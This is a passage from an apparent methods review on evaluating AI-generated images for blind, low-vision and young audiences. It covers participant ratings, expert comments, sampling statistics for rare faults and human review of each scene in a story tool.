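Ratings can cover needs that are hard to test with a task, such as whether a picture is reassuring. The intended viewers are usually the best people to ask. Gao and colleagues 3D-printed their tactile graphics and tested them in person with blind and low-vision participants and with blindfolded sighted people. Participants consistently preferred these graphics to the alternatives. The blind participants' answers should count for more, since sighted people have little practice in reading by touch.

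Children can take part too. For *Opportunities for AI-Enhanced Visual Story Creation by Blind and Low-Vision Children* (2026), researchers interviewed 10 such children and their parents, and had them try pictures made with ChatGPT as well as tactile and touchscreen materials. Ten children are too few to rank generators, so a study like this is more useful for discovering needs that the designers of a rating form didn't anticipate.

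By contrast, no children or families took part in the evaluation of AdaptED Stories, which Enkhjargal and colleagues list as a limitation. The therapist's worry about the barbershop is an informed guess about how a child would react. It justifies changing the picture, but it can't show how often the picture upsets children.

How researchers collect and combine the ratings also matters. Hall and colleagues recommend asking people inside and outside the region an image depicts, and telling them whether to use a given definition or their own judgment. They warn against majority votes. If a viewer in Africa rejects a picture of an African street but viewers in Europe and Southeast Asia accept it, a majority vote overrules the person who knows the place best. Reporting the three answers separately would keep that objection visible.

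An overall rating also doesn't tell a developer what to fix. In *TactileEval*, Khan, Akkasi and Komeili (2026) criticize existing ratings of tactile graphics for this, and use experts' written comments to divide quality into five categories. Comments also added information about the chest X-rays in the study by Woodland and colleagues. Five specialists tried to separate real images from generated ones, and accepted 48% of the generated images as real for both the best generator and the one that distorted anatomy. Radiologists found the difference when they looked at 35 images from each generator, ranked the generators and described the faults.

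### Reviewing the worst images

A task test or a set of ratings will probably miss a fault that affects one image in a thousand. A random sample of 100 images would miss it about 90% of the time. Reviewers would need to look at about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, which is feasible for a large company but not for a school.

Reviewers can save time by starting with the images most likely to be bad. A program can measure the distance from each generated image to its nearest neighbour in the vetted reference set and list the most distant images first. It makes sense to use more than one feature extractor, because each misses different faults, and to add the images that a safety detector flags.

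Such a list reflects only what the extractors and detectors register. An image that shows a dose of four tablets instead of one, or a laugh that seems unkind, could appear anywhere in it. Reviewers should therefore also look at a random sample, and the people who use the images need an easy way to report bad ones. If a reviewer finds no fault in n random images, the true fault rate is, as a rule of thumb, probably below 3/n. After 300 images without a fault, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1%.

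When the stakes are high and the set is small, someone who knows the audience can check every image. In AdaptED Stories, the practitioner reviews each scene, can have the program redraw it, and saves the story before reading it with the child. Reviewing the three to five scenes in a typical story doesn't take long, and it lets the practitioner ask for a specific change. For example, the therapist suggested replacing the laughing figures in the barbershop with people sitting calmly.
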